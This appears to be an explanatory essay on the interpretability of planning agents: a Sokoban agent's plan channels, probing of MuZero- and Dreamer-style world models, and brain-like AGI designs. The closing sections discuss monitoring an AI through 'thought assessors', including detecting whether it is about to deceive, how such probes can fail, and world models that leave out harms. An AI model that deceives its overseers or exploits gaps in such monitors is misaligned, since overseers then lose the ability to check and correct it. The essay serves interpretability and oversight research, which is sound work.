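Editing the box and player channels together succeeded in 88.1 per cent of cases. The 2024 probes scored 82.5 per cent for boxes and 20.7 per cent for the player by the same lenient count. The combined edit's advantage over the box probe is within the margin of error. The player channels score low partly because the test included moments when the player was pushing a box, when the box channels determine the move. The near-perfect scores for the next-action channels are less impressive than they look because these channels sit just before the output.

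The first three groups, 59 channels in total, are the path channels. Another test checked whether they hold the plan from one move to the next. At every step, the researchers replaced a group's activations with those the network would have produced from an empty memory and the previous position alone. This erases what the channels have built up over earlier moves but keeps what they can compute in one step. Doing this to the path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Part of that gap could arise because there are more path channels, but replacing the activations of a random 37 of them still reduced the solve rate by 41.3 per cent. The test does not measure how much the other channels contribute within a single step.

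Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. The agent needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square. If one box will go right from a square now and another will go down from it later, a long-term channel stores "down" while the active "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel. Once the first box has passed, the suppression ends and "down" moves into the short-term channel.

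The network's individual channels are unusually easy to interpret. In 2024 the team also trained sparse autoencoders on the network, and every interpretable feature they found was already present in a single channel. The autoencoder features matched the agent's next move less well than the channels did, with F1 scores 5.9 points lower on average. Superposition, the reason for using sparse autoencoders on language models, seems to be only a minor problem in this network.

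### How a route grows

The weights show how the path channels get their contents. Kernels that read the board start the process by activating squares ahead of each box and squares that lead into each target. Further kernels then extend these short segments. For the channel that marks pushes to the right, a simplified version of the rule, without the gates, is

new(x, y) = a × old(x − 1, y) + b × old(x + 1, y)

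The first term extends a route forwards from the square on the left. The second extends a route backwards from the square on the right, for example when the route starts at a target. Other kernels handle turns by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. These kernels have smaller weights, so a route tends to go straight until something stops it.

Walls, boxes and targets stop a route by contributing negatively to the path channels. At a wall, the activation can become strongly negative, and the kernels that extended the route then carry the negative value back along it. The short-term channels for different directions also inhibit each other at each square, so the direction with the strongest activation suppresses the rest. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism.

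These steps are easy to follow by hand on a three-by-three board. Columns run from a to c and rows from 1 at the top to 3 at the bottom. The box is on a1, the target is c3, and the walls are on c1, b2 and c2. The box could start by going right, which leads to a dead end, or down, which leads to the target via a2, a3 and b3. The example ignores where the player has to stand and uses illustrative numbers. An extension passes on 0.8 of a square's activation, a wall produces −1, and each negative value is added once to the square before it. When two directions compete, each loses an amount equal to half the other's activation.

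| Stage | "Right" at a1, b1, c1 | "Down" at a1, a2 | "Right" at a3, b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at the box and the target | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Extend by one square | 1, 0.8, 0 | 1, 0.8 | 0.8, 1 |
| Reach the wall on c1 | 1, 0.8, −1 | 1, 0.8 | 0.8, 1 |
| Carry the negative value to b1 | 1, −0.2, −1 | 1, 0.8 | 0.8, 1 |
| Carry it to a1 | 0.8, −0.2, −1 | 1, 0.8 | 0.8, 1 |
| Compete at a1, first round | 0.3, −0.2, −1 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.8, 1 |
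| Compete at a1, second round | 0, −0.2, −1 | 0.45, 0.8 | 0.8, 1 |

After one extension, the route down from the box meets the route back from the target, because pushing down from a2 puts the box on a3. The top route looks equally good at a1 until the wall's negative value arrives there. Two rounds of competition then remove the top route. In the real network, the winning direction also reinforces itself, so it doesn't necessarily shrink as it does in this example.

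The network then turns the box's route into a move. One kernel copies the "box down" channel into a "player down" channel, shifted up one square to where the player must stand to push. The player channels extend their routes to reach the boxes. The next-action channels on the grid then pick out the move planned at the player's square, and the pooled channels spread it across the board, where the final MLP reads it.

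### Testing the mechanism

Taufeeque and colleagues tested pruning on a large level where the route back from the target runs into a wall and has to go another way. When they forced the activation around that wall to be positive, the network kept the blocked route and tried to join its two ends through the wall. They repeated the edit on 512 levels, at moments when a planned route had lost more than half its activation next to a square with negative activation. The edit prevented the loss in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9 per cent for short-term ones, where negative values also come from competition between directions and from rules for avoiding traps.

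To test how the agent chooses between competing routes, researchers built a level with two equally good ones. Normally, the slightly more strongly activated route soon suppressed the other. When the researchers set the kernels linking the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

The researchers describe the activations as similar to a value function, which in a search program estimates how good a plan is. The comparison is only partly apt, because the agent's reward penalises every step, so a good value function should prefer short routes, but the activations do not measure a route's length. In one test, the researchers started the network with two partly finished routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares from completion. The network chose the longer one, whose activation was stronger. When the longer route needed three more squares instead, the network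 chose the shorter one. It usually picks short routes because they take fewer extensions to complete and so are finished first.

The network chooses between competing routes by scoring them, which is closer to search than anything researchers have shown in Leela. But it scores fragments of routes for each box separately, whereas a conventional search program evaluates whole future positions. Taufeeque and colleagues present the agent as a real example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. That claim depends on whether choosing between routes this way counts as reasoning about a goal.

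An explanation based on weights has a clear advantage over the attribution graphs used on language models, because the kernels are the same for every board, while a graph describes only one prompt. But the tidy extension patterns in the paper are averages over many kernels. When the researchers plotted the individual kernels that extend "box down" routes, most did not show the ideal pattern, so the algorithm describes the kernels' combined effect better than it describes any single kernel.

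### Larger boards and new networks

A correct explanation should let us predict how the agent fails and repair it. The recurrent layers can run on a board of any size, but the final MLP cannot, so for larger boards the team replaced it with a small probe that reads the next move from the last layer. The agent then solved a simple zigzag level up to 15 by 15 squares but failed at 16 by 16 and above, however long it was given to compute. It also solved the level from the pruning test at 20 by 20, but not at 30 by 30 or 40 by 40.

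Activation in the path channels faded as a route grew, and plans died out after 10 to 15 squares, probably because the agent had never needed longer ones in training. Multiplying the kernels that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 and the other level at 40 by 40, without any retraining. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on the 40-by-40 board got stuck in a loop, unable to backtrack, and activations elsewhere changed chaotically.

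This is strong evidence that fading caused the failures, but weaker evidence for the exact mechanism, because the edit scaled every kernel that reads the hidden state, including those that do not extend routes. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well.

The same structures appeared in four more DRC(3,3) networks trained from different random seeds. This time a program labelled the channels by how well each predicted future moves. It found 28 to 36 planning channels per network, compared with 38 in the original. All the networks had short-term and long-term channels and kernels that extend routes in both directions, and most showed the winner-takes-all pattern clearly. On the original network, the program's labels for box and player channels matched the human labels with an F1 of 73.7 per cent. Labelling another network of this kind therefore takes much less work than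 labelling the first, but only because the researchers already know what to look for.

### What made this network easier to interpret

The layout of the network's state probably helped most. A researcher who wants to know what the network plans for a square can look at that square's position in the state, much as Jenner and colleagues could start from the square h4 in Leela. The channels are shifted from the board by at most two squares in each direction, and a simple regression found the shifts. Because the same kernels act everywhere, explaining one kernel explains its effect on every square. Each kernel reaches only one square in any direction, so the plan grows slowly enough to watch.

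Recurrence seems to matter less for reading the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a Sokoban agent without recurrence, a convolutional network that computes everything afresh at each move. A linear probe predicted the directions of its future box pushes with an F1 of 84.5 per cent, similar to the result for the DRC. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a network of this type, and in a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man. All these networks have states laid out like the board, so the results don't show how hard it would be to read a plan without that layout.

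A recurrent agent built for a less orderly environment might keep its state in one long vector whose entries don't correspond to places in the world, and its weights would not repeat across space. A researcher could still train probes to predict the agent's later behaviour, because recording that behaviour requires no knowledge of the rules, but would first have to decide which future events to look for. The direction of the next push from each square was an easy guess in Sokoban, but the parts of a plan may not take such an obvious form in an agent that handles email or runs experiments.

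Researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand, which would be impractical for a state with many thousands of units. In larger networks, each unit may also have several meanings, and the results on recurrent language models suggest that these are harder to separate in a recurrent state than in the residual stream. Because the researchers knew the game's rules, they could construct levels with exactly two routes, or one dead end, to isolate a single mechanism. They could still do this for a large agent in a simulated environment, but it would be harder for one acting in the real world.

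Even in this small network, the explanation is incomplete. It leaves out the 21 unlabelled channels, which Taufeeque and colleagues describe in one place as not very useful and in another as sometimes important and apparently used on harder levels. Routes also tend to grow towards boxes and targets up to 10 to 15 squares away, and nobody has found out how. The agent sometimes saves steps by pushing one box part of the way, moving another and then returning to the first, but the algorithm doesn't explain when it switches. Moving the player by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle's shape, can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

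## Can the world model of a planning agent be read?

Researchers can read parts of a planning agent's world model, and they know where to look because engineers build it as a separate part of the agent. Reading the model does not always explain what the agent does. Some agents learn models that can omit anything irrelevant to reward, and an agent can score well even when its model predicts the effects of actions badly.

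### Parts with known jobs

A model-based agent stores what it has learned about how actions change its environment in a separate transition model, so a researcher can give that model any state and action and see the output without running the rest of the agent. The researcher can test the value network in the same way and inspect the search tree, if there is one. By contrast, Taufeeque and colleagues had to examine the network's kernels to find out what their model-free Sokoban agent had learned about moving boxes, and researchers needed probes with the right labels to find the board inside Othello-GPT.

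Some world models include a decoder that turns internal states back into images, so people can watch the model's predictions. *Learning Robust Dynamics through Variational Sparse Gating* (2022) describes a test in which the world model of the DreamerV2 agent received 15 frames of video and predicted the next 35. In the decoded frames, objects changed colour and lost their shape, which are mistakes people can spot without knowing anything about neural networks.

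A saved search tree is less informative than it looks. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, picks the next action to explore by finding the largest value of

score(a) = Q(a) + c × π(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value the search has found after action a, and π(a) is the probability the policy network gave that action before the search began. N is the total number of visits, N(a) is the number of visits to a, and c is about 1.25. Suppose two moves both have an average value of 0.5, but the policy network gave one a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.1. After 100 visits, with 70 to the first move and 9 to the second, their scores are about equal (0.623 and 0.625). The search has visited the first move nearly eight times as often, even though both have the same average value. MuZero chooses its move by these visit counts, so in this case the tree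 mostly reflects the probabilities the policy network gave before the search.

Where the search did find a difference in value, the tree shows which branch produced it, but not why the value network rated that branch higher. Each node in MuZero's tree is also just a list of numbers, so a researcher first has to work out what they represent.

### What each model learns to predict

How hard that is depends partly on what training required the model to predict. DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, trains its policy entirely on futures predicted by its world model. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) sets out the core of that model as follows:

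h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

z_t ~ q(z | h_t, x_t)

ẑ_t ~ p(z | h_t)

The recurrent memory h_t summarises earlier states and actions. The encoder q combines it with the current image x_t to produce the state z_t, while the dynamics predictor p predicts that state from the memory alone. In a latent rollout there is no image, so the prediction ẑ_t replaces z_t. Other networks use the memory and the state to predict the reward, whether the episode continues, and the image itself. Reconstructing the image requires the model to keep information about the scene, whether or not that information affects reward.

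MuZero has no such requirement. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero. The paper argues that when the representation, the model and the planner are learned separately, the agent cannot adapt its representation to planning and errors may compound. MuZero instead trains its networks together to predict only the reward, the value of the state and the move probabilities that its search will produce.

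TD-MPC2, an agent for controlling simulated bodies, also learns to predict reward and value, and trains its predicted next state to match the encoding of the next observation. Models of the JEPA type (joint-embedding predictive architecture) can do without reward altogether. Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026), in *LpWM*, give the training loss of one such model as

‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖ + λR(z_{t+1})

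The first term is the distance between the predicted and the actual encoding of the next image. With this term alone, the encoder could give every image the same vector, which is trivial to predict. The second term, R, prevents this by pushing the encodings towards a chosen spread of values.

| System | Learns to predict | Built-in decoder | Use of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Next internal state, reward, end of episode, image | Yes | Training a policy |
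| MuZero | Reward, value, move probabilities | No | Tree search |
| TD-MPC2 | Next internal state, reward, value | No | Planning short action sequences |
| LeWorldModel (JEPA) | Next internal state | No | A planner added after training |

### A model that only has to get the value right

A model is value-equivalent if planning with it gives the same values as planning with the real environment. Such a model can treat two situations as identical whenever the difference between them has no effect on future reward. For example, a delivery robot rewarded only for parcels could have a value-equivalent model that does not represent whether the robot knocks over a vase. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that, under a modest smoothness assumption, minimising a variant of MuZero's loss also brings the model closer to value equivalence, at least for the policy that collected the training data.

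Nothing in MuZero's training requires its internal states to describe the world, so a researcher who looks in them for an object such as a vase may find no trace of it. This is the main objection to the hope that planning agents will be easy to interpret. The missing information could be what matters most for safety, because the model is least likely to represent harms that the reward ignores.

In practice, MuZero's models also fall short of value equivalence. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They gave each model a sequence of actions and compared the rewards it predicted with the real ones:

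error = |Σ γ^k r_k − Σ γ^k u_k|

Here r_k is the real reward after k steps, u_k is the predicted reward, and γ is slightly below 1 so that later rewards count for less. Predictions a step or so ahead were highly accurate, but errors grew steadily over longer sequences, even within the five or ten steps used in training and even for the agent's usual behaviour.

The model's errors were larger still for unusual behaviour. When He and colleagues ranked all short action sequences by how likely the agent was to take them, the least likely had the largest errors. This limits what planning can find. The researchers replaced the policy network's suggestions with equal probabilities for every action, and estimated values by random play inside the learned model. The search then partly worked in Cart Pole, though much less well than with the true rules, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.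 The policy network's suggestions therefore not only save time but also keep the search among actions that the model predicts well.

A common way to explain a decision is to ask what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In a MuZero search tree, this means reading the branches the agent was unlikely to take, which the search explores least and where the model is least accurate. The tree still shows what the agent calculated, but it is a poor guide to the real consequences of the rejected actions.

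It is also unclear how often the search decides the move. In experiments by He and colleagues, planning clearly improved on the policy network throughout training, but they cite earlier work in which planning at test time added little in most domains. They speculate that the learned model may help MuZero mainly by giving it a more powerful way to represent values and policies. If so, much of what a researcher wants to explain would be in the networks' weights rather than in the search tree.

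### Decoding a search tree

Adding a decoder lets researchers view the states in a planning agent's search tree as images. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained small versions of MuZero on 9×9 Go, on Gomoku, where five stones in a row win, and on three Atari games. They also trained a decoder, alongside the other networks, to redraw the board or screen from the internal state. The results therefore describe a modified MuZero, whose internal states had to hold enough detail to redraw the image.

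Decoded positions from familiar Go and Gomoku games were accurate. In the Atari games, the outlines were mostly right, but small moving objects were decoded poorly. The ball was missing in Breakout, and the ghosts were blurred in Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers then ran the transition model forward without further input from the game. Board positions stayed clear for a few steps but were blurred by the twentieth. Atari screens deteriorated sooner, possibly because training covered rollouts of only five steps.

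In one Gomoku search tree, the decoded boards matched the real ones at every node that a legal game could reach. They were blurred at nodes reached by moves onto occupied points or moves played after Black had won. MuZero's search can explore such moves because the model learns the rules from experience. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black's victory, and the value still favoured Black. Across 500 games, the values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of play. The internal state seems to retain the result of the game even when the board decoded from it is meaningless.

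A single node's value can also be misleading. The search averages the values below each move, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. If the true value is 0.5 and three nodes estimate 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4, all three are wrong but their mean is 0.5. Guei and colleagues found that averaging over 15 or 30 steps reduced the errors considerably in Go. It made no difference in Pong because the errors were consistently in one direction, though they stayed within a narrow range. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, performance fell once the search used thousands of simulations, possibly because errors had accumulated deeper in the tree.

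So a researcher who attributes a move to one surprising node may be pointing to an error that the rest of the tree cancels out. An explanation of the move has to cover the average across the tree, which in a large search combines hundreds of states.

### Memory in DreamerV3

Researchers can study the networks inside a planning agent with the same methods they use on any other network. In the NeurIPS workshop paper *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of DreamerV3 that store memories and act on them. Their method learns which weights to keep and which to switch off. Circuits with as little as 0.16 per cent of the original parameters retained full performance on the task. When the researchers used these circuits to guide changes to the weights, the agent's behaviour changed as intended in 90 per cent of cases on average.

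By the tests used for language-model circuits, this is good evidence that the circuits are sufficient, and the edits show that they affect behaviour. It is weaker as an explanation, because 0.16 per cent of a network with ten million weights is still 16,000 weights, and keeping the right ones does not reveal what they compute. The circuits also improved agents that had not finished training, which is useful but suggests that choosing which weights to keep is partly a form of training. A circuit may therefore perform well in a way that the full network did not.

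Probing a world model also requires choosing the right representation. DreamerV3 computes probabilities over possible states from an image, then samples a state. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested six internal representations at four stages of training. Only the scores used to compute those probabilities reliably revealed the current value of the quantity that mattered for the task. The sampled state, the most likely state and the recurrent memory did not, and drawing up to 1,024 samples still fell short of the scores. A researcher who probed only the sample, which the agent uses for its next prediction, would have concluded that the information was absent.

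Another kind of world model has internals more like those of a language model. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* reports roughly linear representations of the game state in two learned game simulators with different architectures. One of them, IRIS, is a transformer, and some of its attention heads attend mainly to the parts of the screen that contain game objects.

### Comparing a prediction with the next observation

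A probe on a single state cannot test whether a world model predicts well. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, propose a test that does. Let s be the true state of the environment, and let f(s, a) be the state that really follows action a. E is the encoder, applied here to what the agent observes in a given state, and T is the learned transition model. In a faithful world model,

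E(f(s, a)) = T(E(s), a)

The left side is the encoding of the state after a real step, and the right side is the internal state the model predicts from its encoding of the state before that step. The two should match. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider add that different true states must have different encodings, since a model that encoded every state identically would meet the first condition.

They measure the match after H steps with a score called latent rollout consistency (LRC):

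LRC(H) = 1 − Σ(z_H − ẑ_H)² / Σ(z_H − z̄_H)²

Here z_H is the encoding of the real observations up to step H, ẑ_H is the state predicted from the starting point and the recorded actions, and z̄_H is the average encoding across episodes. As with the r² scores for AlphaZero's probes, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. A negative score is worse than always predicting the average.

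As an example of the score, suppose the internal state simply stores a swinging pendulum's angle and velocity. The pendulum is passing through its lowest point, where gravity does not change its speed, so after a tenth of a second its angle is 0.1 times its velocity. The table shows the score for the angle only, using three episodes with velocities of −2, 0 and 2 radians per second. The numbers are illustrative.

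| Predicted movement | Angle, velocity −2 | Angle, velocity 0 | Angle, velocity 2 | LRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Half the correct distance | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct distance, wrong direction | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −3 |

For the last row, the squared errors are 0.16, 0 and 0.16, and the real angles' squared distances from their average are 0.04, 0 and 0.04. That gives 1 − 0.32/0.08 = −3. All four models store the starting angle and velocity perfectly, so a probe on the starting state would give each of them a perfect score.

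Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed the same point with a planner that used the true Cart Pole simulator as its world model. When they added noise to the simulator's predictions, probes still recovered every state perfectly, but the planner's reward fell along with LRC. When they added noise to the encoder instead, LRC collapsed but reward could stay high, so a low LRC doesn't always mean that the agent will fail.

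### High scores with poor rollouts

They then tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simple tasks: swinging a pendulum upright, doing the same with a pole on a cart, and touching a target with a two-jointed arm. One version of each model learned from images and another from the true positions and velocities.

A model's reward was often a poor guide to the quality of its rollouts. On the cart task, a TD-MPC2 model that saw one image and the true velocities earned a reward of 865, close to the 878 earned by the version with full access to the state, but its LRC fell from 79.5 per cent after 10 steps to 5.0 per cent after 30. When LeWorldModel learned from three images at a time, its LRC after 10 steps was 96.7 per cent, but it earned a reward of only 151, perhaps because swinging the pole up takes longer than the period it could predict well.

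An agent can succeed with a poor model partly because it gets a new observation at every step, so it does not depend on long predictions. Its policy and value networks may also contain information about consequences that the transition model lacks. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that these networks may compensate for the model's errors. If they do, a researcher who reads only the world model will miss part of what determines the agent's actions.

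Probes predicted positions more accurately than velocities. In most conditions, their error was 0 to 7 per cent of that of a control probe trained on shuffled labels for positions, and 3 to 22 per cent for velocities. A single image of a pendulum shows its angle but not which way it is swinging, so a model that learns from images has to work out velocity from several images. When TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel received one image instead of three, the probes' velocity error rose to about 130 per cent of the control's, so velocity was effectively unreadable.

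Supplying the true velocities greatly improved the rollouts of TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel, but not those of DreamerV3. Missing velocity was only part of the problem. In another test, LeWorldModel received all the true positions and velocities, scrambled with a reversible formula. It still solved the cart task with one layer of scrambling but failed with two, although both inputs contained the same information.

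The abstract's claim that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment is too strong for models given the true state. With the true state on the cart task, LeWorldModel had an LRC of 99.9 per cent after 30 steps and a reward of 757, which the paper counts as high. The comparison between models also favours LeWorldModel, because the researchers tested every model on random actions and half of LeWorldModel's training data came from the same kind of random behaviour, while TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 learned from data they had collected themselves. Learned models do worse on actions the agent rarely takes, as He and colleagues found for MuZero. That weakness can't explain the whole gap between results with images and with true states, because TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 predicted the same random episodes well when they received the true state.

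Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples to the idea that successful control implies an accurate model, not as a claim about all world models. Their tasks are deterministic and have at most six state variables. They argue that a model that fails on these tasks is unlikely to do better in a more complex system.

### What an action will change

A planner compares actions, so its world model has to predict how their outcomes differ. A model could predict the overall course of events well and still get those differences wrong. For example, if a simulated animal is running fast, it will probably still be running fast five time steps later, whichever actions it takes. A model that predicts only this will have small errors but be of little help in choosing an action.

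Vakalis designed an audit for these differences. It proceeds through three gates, and a model reaches the last only if it passes the others.

1. Capture: a linear readout must be able to recover the quantity of interest, such as speed, from the model's encoding of a real state.
2. Resolution: when researchers try different actions in the real environment and encode the results, the same readout must detect the differences the actions made.
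3. Propagation: the model predicts the results of those actions itself, and the readout's answers for the predicted states should match the real effects.

Without the earlier gates, a failure at the third would be ambiguous, because the readout might be unable to detect speed in any state. In the Cheetah task, which simulates a two-legged runner, the quantity was the torso's speed five steps after a brief change to the runner's actions. The table gives R² scores. In the last column, a score below zero means the prediction was worse than one that assumes the actions have no effect.

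| Task and model | Current speed | Real effects of actions | Predicted effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel (3 runs) | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA (5 runs) | Passed | About 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Finger Spin, LeWorldModel (3 runs) | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

On Cheetah, the readout could recover the current speed from LeWorldModel fairly well, but the predicted effects had squared errors more than four times those of the no-effect baseline. The resolution scores were low, with the readout explaining no more than a fifth of the variation between actions even when given the real outcomes. A perfect transition model would therefore also have scored poorly on this test, but it should not have scored far below zero.

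The models did take the actions into account. Overall, the predicted change in the internal state closely resembled the real one, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89. But the part of the change that the readout uses for speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. Both can be true if, for example, an action really changes two features by (6, 1), where only the second tracks speed, and the model predicts (6, −2). The cosine similarity is 0.88, but the model predicts that speed will fall when it will actually rise. A researcher who checked only the overall similarity would miss this error.

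PreJEPA, which predicts the features of a frozen image-recognition network, predicted effects close to zero, so it underestimated what actions do instead of getting them badly wrong. In Finger Spin, where a simulated finger spins an object, one of three LeWorldModel runs scored below zero, although the runs differed only in their random seed. In all 11 runs, the predicted outcomes were less accurate than the readout's answers for the real outcomes.

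Measures based on reward did not reveal such problems. Vakalis also compared five released sizes of TD-MPC2 on Cheetah, using a simpler test of how well each predicted task-related quantities. Models with larger errors on this test tended to earn lower returns (a rank correlation of −0.90), while the error in predicted reward stayed small and varied little between models. The largest model was among the best at predicting reward but the worst at predicting the other quantities, and it performed very poorly when it planned. Because the comparison covers only five related models on one task, it can only suggest a pattern.

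Vakalis cautions that the audit's results cover only two tasks, one quantity in each and a horizon of five steps. They do not show that planning with these models fails, or that one architecture is better than another. On a different set of test states, LeWorldModel did not pass the resolution gate, so the audit produced no result for its predictions. Three TD-MPC2 runs also stopped before the last gate. A test that often produces no result will be hard to rely on for larger systems.

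A prediction can be readable even when it is wrong. If a world model wrongly predicts that an action will increase speed, and a probe correctly decodes that prediction, the researcher learns why the planner chose the action. But the probe was trained on encodings of real observations, and a predicted state may differ from those in ways that change the probe's output without changing the planner's choice. To rule this out, researchers would have to edit the predicted speed and check that the planner's choice changes to match.

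One partial safeguard is to train several models and check where their predictions disagree. Among the five PreJEPA models, disagreement tracked error well in states and actions typical of the trained agent, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Under random actions, where the models were least reliable, the correlation was only 0.03, so disagreement was almost no help in spotting errors.

### Designing a model to be readable

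Adding a decoder doesn't seem to hurt MuZero's play much, at least in small networks. With a decoder, Guei and colleagues' MuZero gained 89 Elo points in Go and 49 in Gomoku, did better in Ms. Pac-Man, and did slightly worse in Breakout and Pong. These differences probably mean little, because the Go rating varied between 919 and 1,131, with no clear trend, when training put more or less emphasis on the decoder and a related consistency term.

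It is less certain that a decoded picture shows what the model represents. Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, points out that an attached decoder has its own learned parameters, so a convincing output may come more from the decoder than from the model. A decoder trained on thousands of Go games could draw a plausible stone where the internal state only weakly indicates one. Liu instead sorts the internal states of V-JEPA 2, a video model, into a few discrete symbols without using labels. The symbols differed reliably between types of action, but they carried at most 0.12 of a possible 3 bits of information about the type, far too little to describe what the model represents.

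Developers may also stop using decoders, because redrawing every pixel can make a model learn details that don't matter for the task. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares DreamerV3 with two variants that learn without redrawing the image. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) presents another, Dreamer-CDP, and reports that it closes the performance gap that had held such designs back. Without a decoder, researchers have no built-in way to view predicted futures and must train a decoder or probes afterwards.

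Sparse internal states are another option. Kuang and colleagues trained a JEPA model, LpWM, whose states contain many exact zeros. In a simple world divided into zones with different movement rules, the pattern of non-zero entries identified the current zone as accurately as the full state did. The sizes of those entries gave a better estimate of the agent's position than the pattern did. A person could therefore read the applicable rules from the pattern and the position from the sizes, without a separate sparse autoencoder.

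Sparsity alone did not produce the most useful division. In a task where a robot gripper moves a cube, the pattern of non-zero entries at first changed mostly when the gripper moved (a correlation of 0.87) and hardly responded to contact with the cube (0.05). Kuang and colleagues then added a training term that controls how the pattern changes over time. The correlation with the gripper's movement fell to 0.40, while the correlation with contact rose to 0.61 and with the cube's movement to 0.80. In this case, the state became easier to read without any change in planning success.

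Sparse states also helped planning when the transition model was of moderate size. With one such design, success at pushing a block into place was 24 to 57 per cent higher than with ordinary dense states. With the most powerful transition models, sparse and dense states performed about equally, so developers of large systems may have little reason to choose sparse states for performance alone. Nobody has shown that the division between pattern and size holds in a complicated environment.

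The most readable world model is an ordinary computer program. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex the source code of games and simulated control tasks and had it write a program to act in each. They report that these programs matched or beat conventionally trained agents with much less experience of the task. People can read both the rules of the environment and the rules the agent follows. The method needs the environment's source code, which exists for a simulator but not for a kitchen or a hospital. An earlier system, WorldCoder, had a language model write a world model as code, based on experience of an environment. Such a model is both learned and readable, as long as a program of manageable length can describe the environment.

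## What would a brain-like design change?

A brain-like design would probably make a few signals easier to read, mainly those for reward and value, because engineers would have built the parts that carry them. Most of what the system learned would still be stored in a large world model without labels, which would keep changing while researchers tried to interpret it. Nobody has built such a system at scale, so the evidence is indirect. Much of it comes from small recurrent networks and from attempts to use complete wiring diagrams to explain other machines and a fly's brain.

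### A learner and a steering system

A brain-like design would use the brain's learning algorithm and large-scale organisation without copying any particular brain neuron by neuron. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has described this kind of system in the most detail. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety: Two subsystems* (revised in 2026; AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), he divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem.

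The learning subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum. On Byrnes's account, it starts with random settings, produces useless output at first and learns within the animal's lifetime. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify what it does, including reflexes and drives such as hunger. It sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. In Byrnes's simplified example, a squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts while a person's rewards high social status, so similar learning algorithms end up with very different skills.

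An AI built this way would be a model-based agent with a reward function that programmers write. Byrnes says no one has yet invented the brain's version of the algorithm, and that inventing it would not explain what it learns. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, he compares knowing how to build a brain-like AGI to knowing how to train a convolutional network, which is far easier than working out what the trained network computes.

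### What might be readable

The steering code should be the easiest part to understand, because people would have written most of it. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* builds on Byrnes's account and predicts that some of the most relevant insights for alignment will come from studying how the steering subsystem trains the learner. But people could not work out the system's goals from the steering code alone. Byrnes points out that a goal such as getting out of debt arises when innate drives interact with learned concepts, and the steering subsystem has no direct access to a concept like debt.

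Byrnes's explanation of why the brain has two visual systems shows how hard it is to connect the two parts. A mouse runs from a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a bird. The visual cortex may learn to represent such shapes, but genes cannot specify in advance which neurons will do it. He therefore argues that the escape reflex needs its own detector in the brainstem. Interpretability researchers looking for a concept in a trained network also don't know in advance which neurons will represent it.

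Byrnes thinks the brain gets around this partly with "thought assessors", small models that learn to predict, from the current thought, things like whether the animal is about to salivate or how good the thought is. They work much like probes, except that the brain uses their outputs. In an AI, programmers could choose what the assessors predict, for instance whether a plan is honest or helpful. Byrnes also suggests adding tens of thousands of assessors, one for every word in the dictionary, whose outputs would go only to the programmers for testing and monitoring.

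This would make some value signals readable while the system runs, but he worries that the view of the world model would be narrow and distorted. Training the assessors is one difficulty. If people label videos in which one character deceives another, an assessor may learn to detect deception by others, but the overseer needs to know whether the AI itself is about to deceive someone. An assessor could also learn an incidental feature of the labelled examples, as the probes for malicious requests in *False Sense of Security* seem to have done.

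Some people are more hopeful because a separate world model would let researchers test a plan before the agent acts. They could run the plan in the model and reject it if the predicted outcome harmed people. On this view, nobody has to understand the policy that produced the plan. In reply, Byrnes describes a world model with 10 million unlabelled nodes and a billion connections, in which a plan is a list of a few thousand node numbers. To reject a harmful plan, someone would still have to know which nodes represent people being harmed.

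That is a strong objection to inspecting plans by hand. It is a weaker objection to screening them for a few specific outcomes, which would require labeling only a small part of the model. Byrnes also accepts that separate modules are better than none. He writes that if an evolutionary search designed the whole system, researchers would be lucky even to find the world model and the value function.

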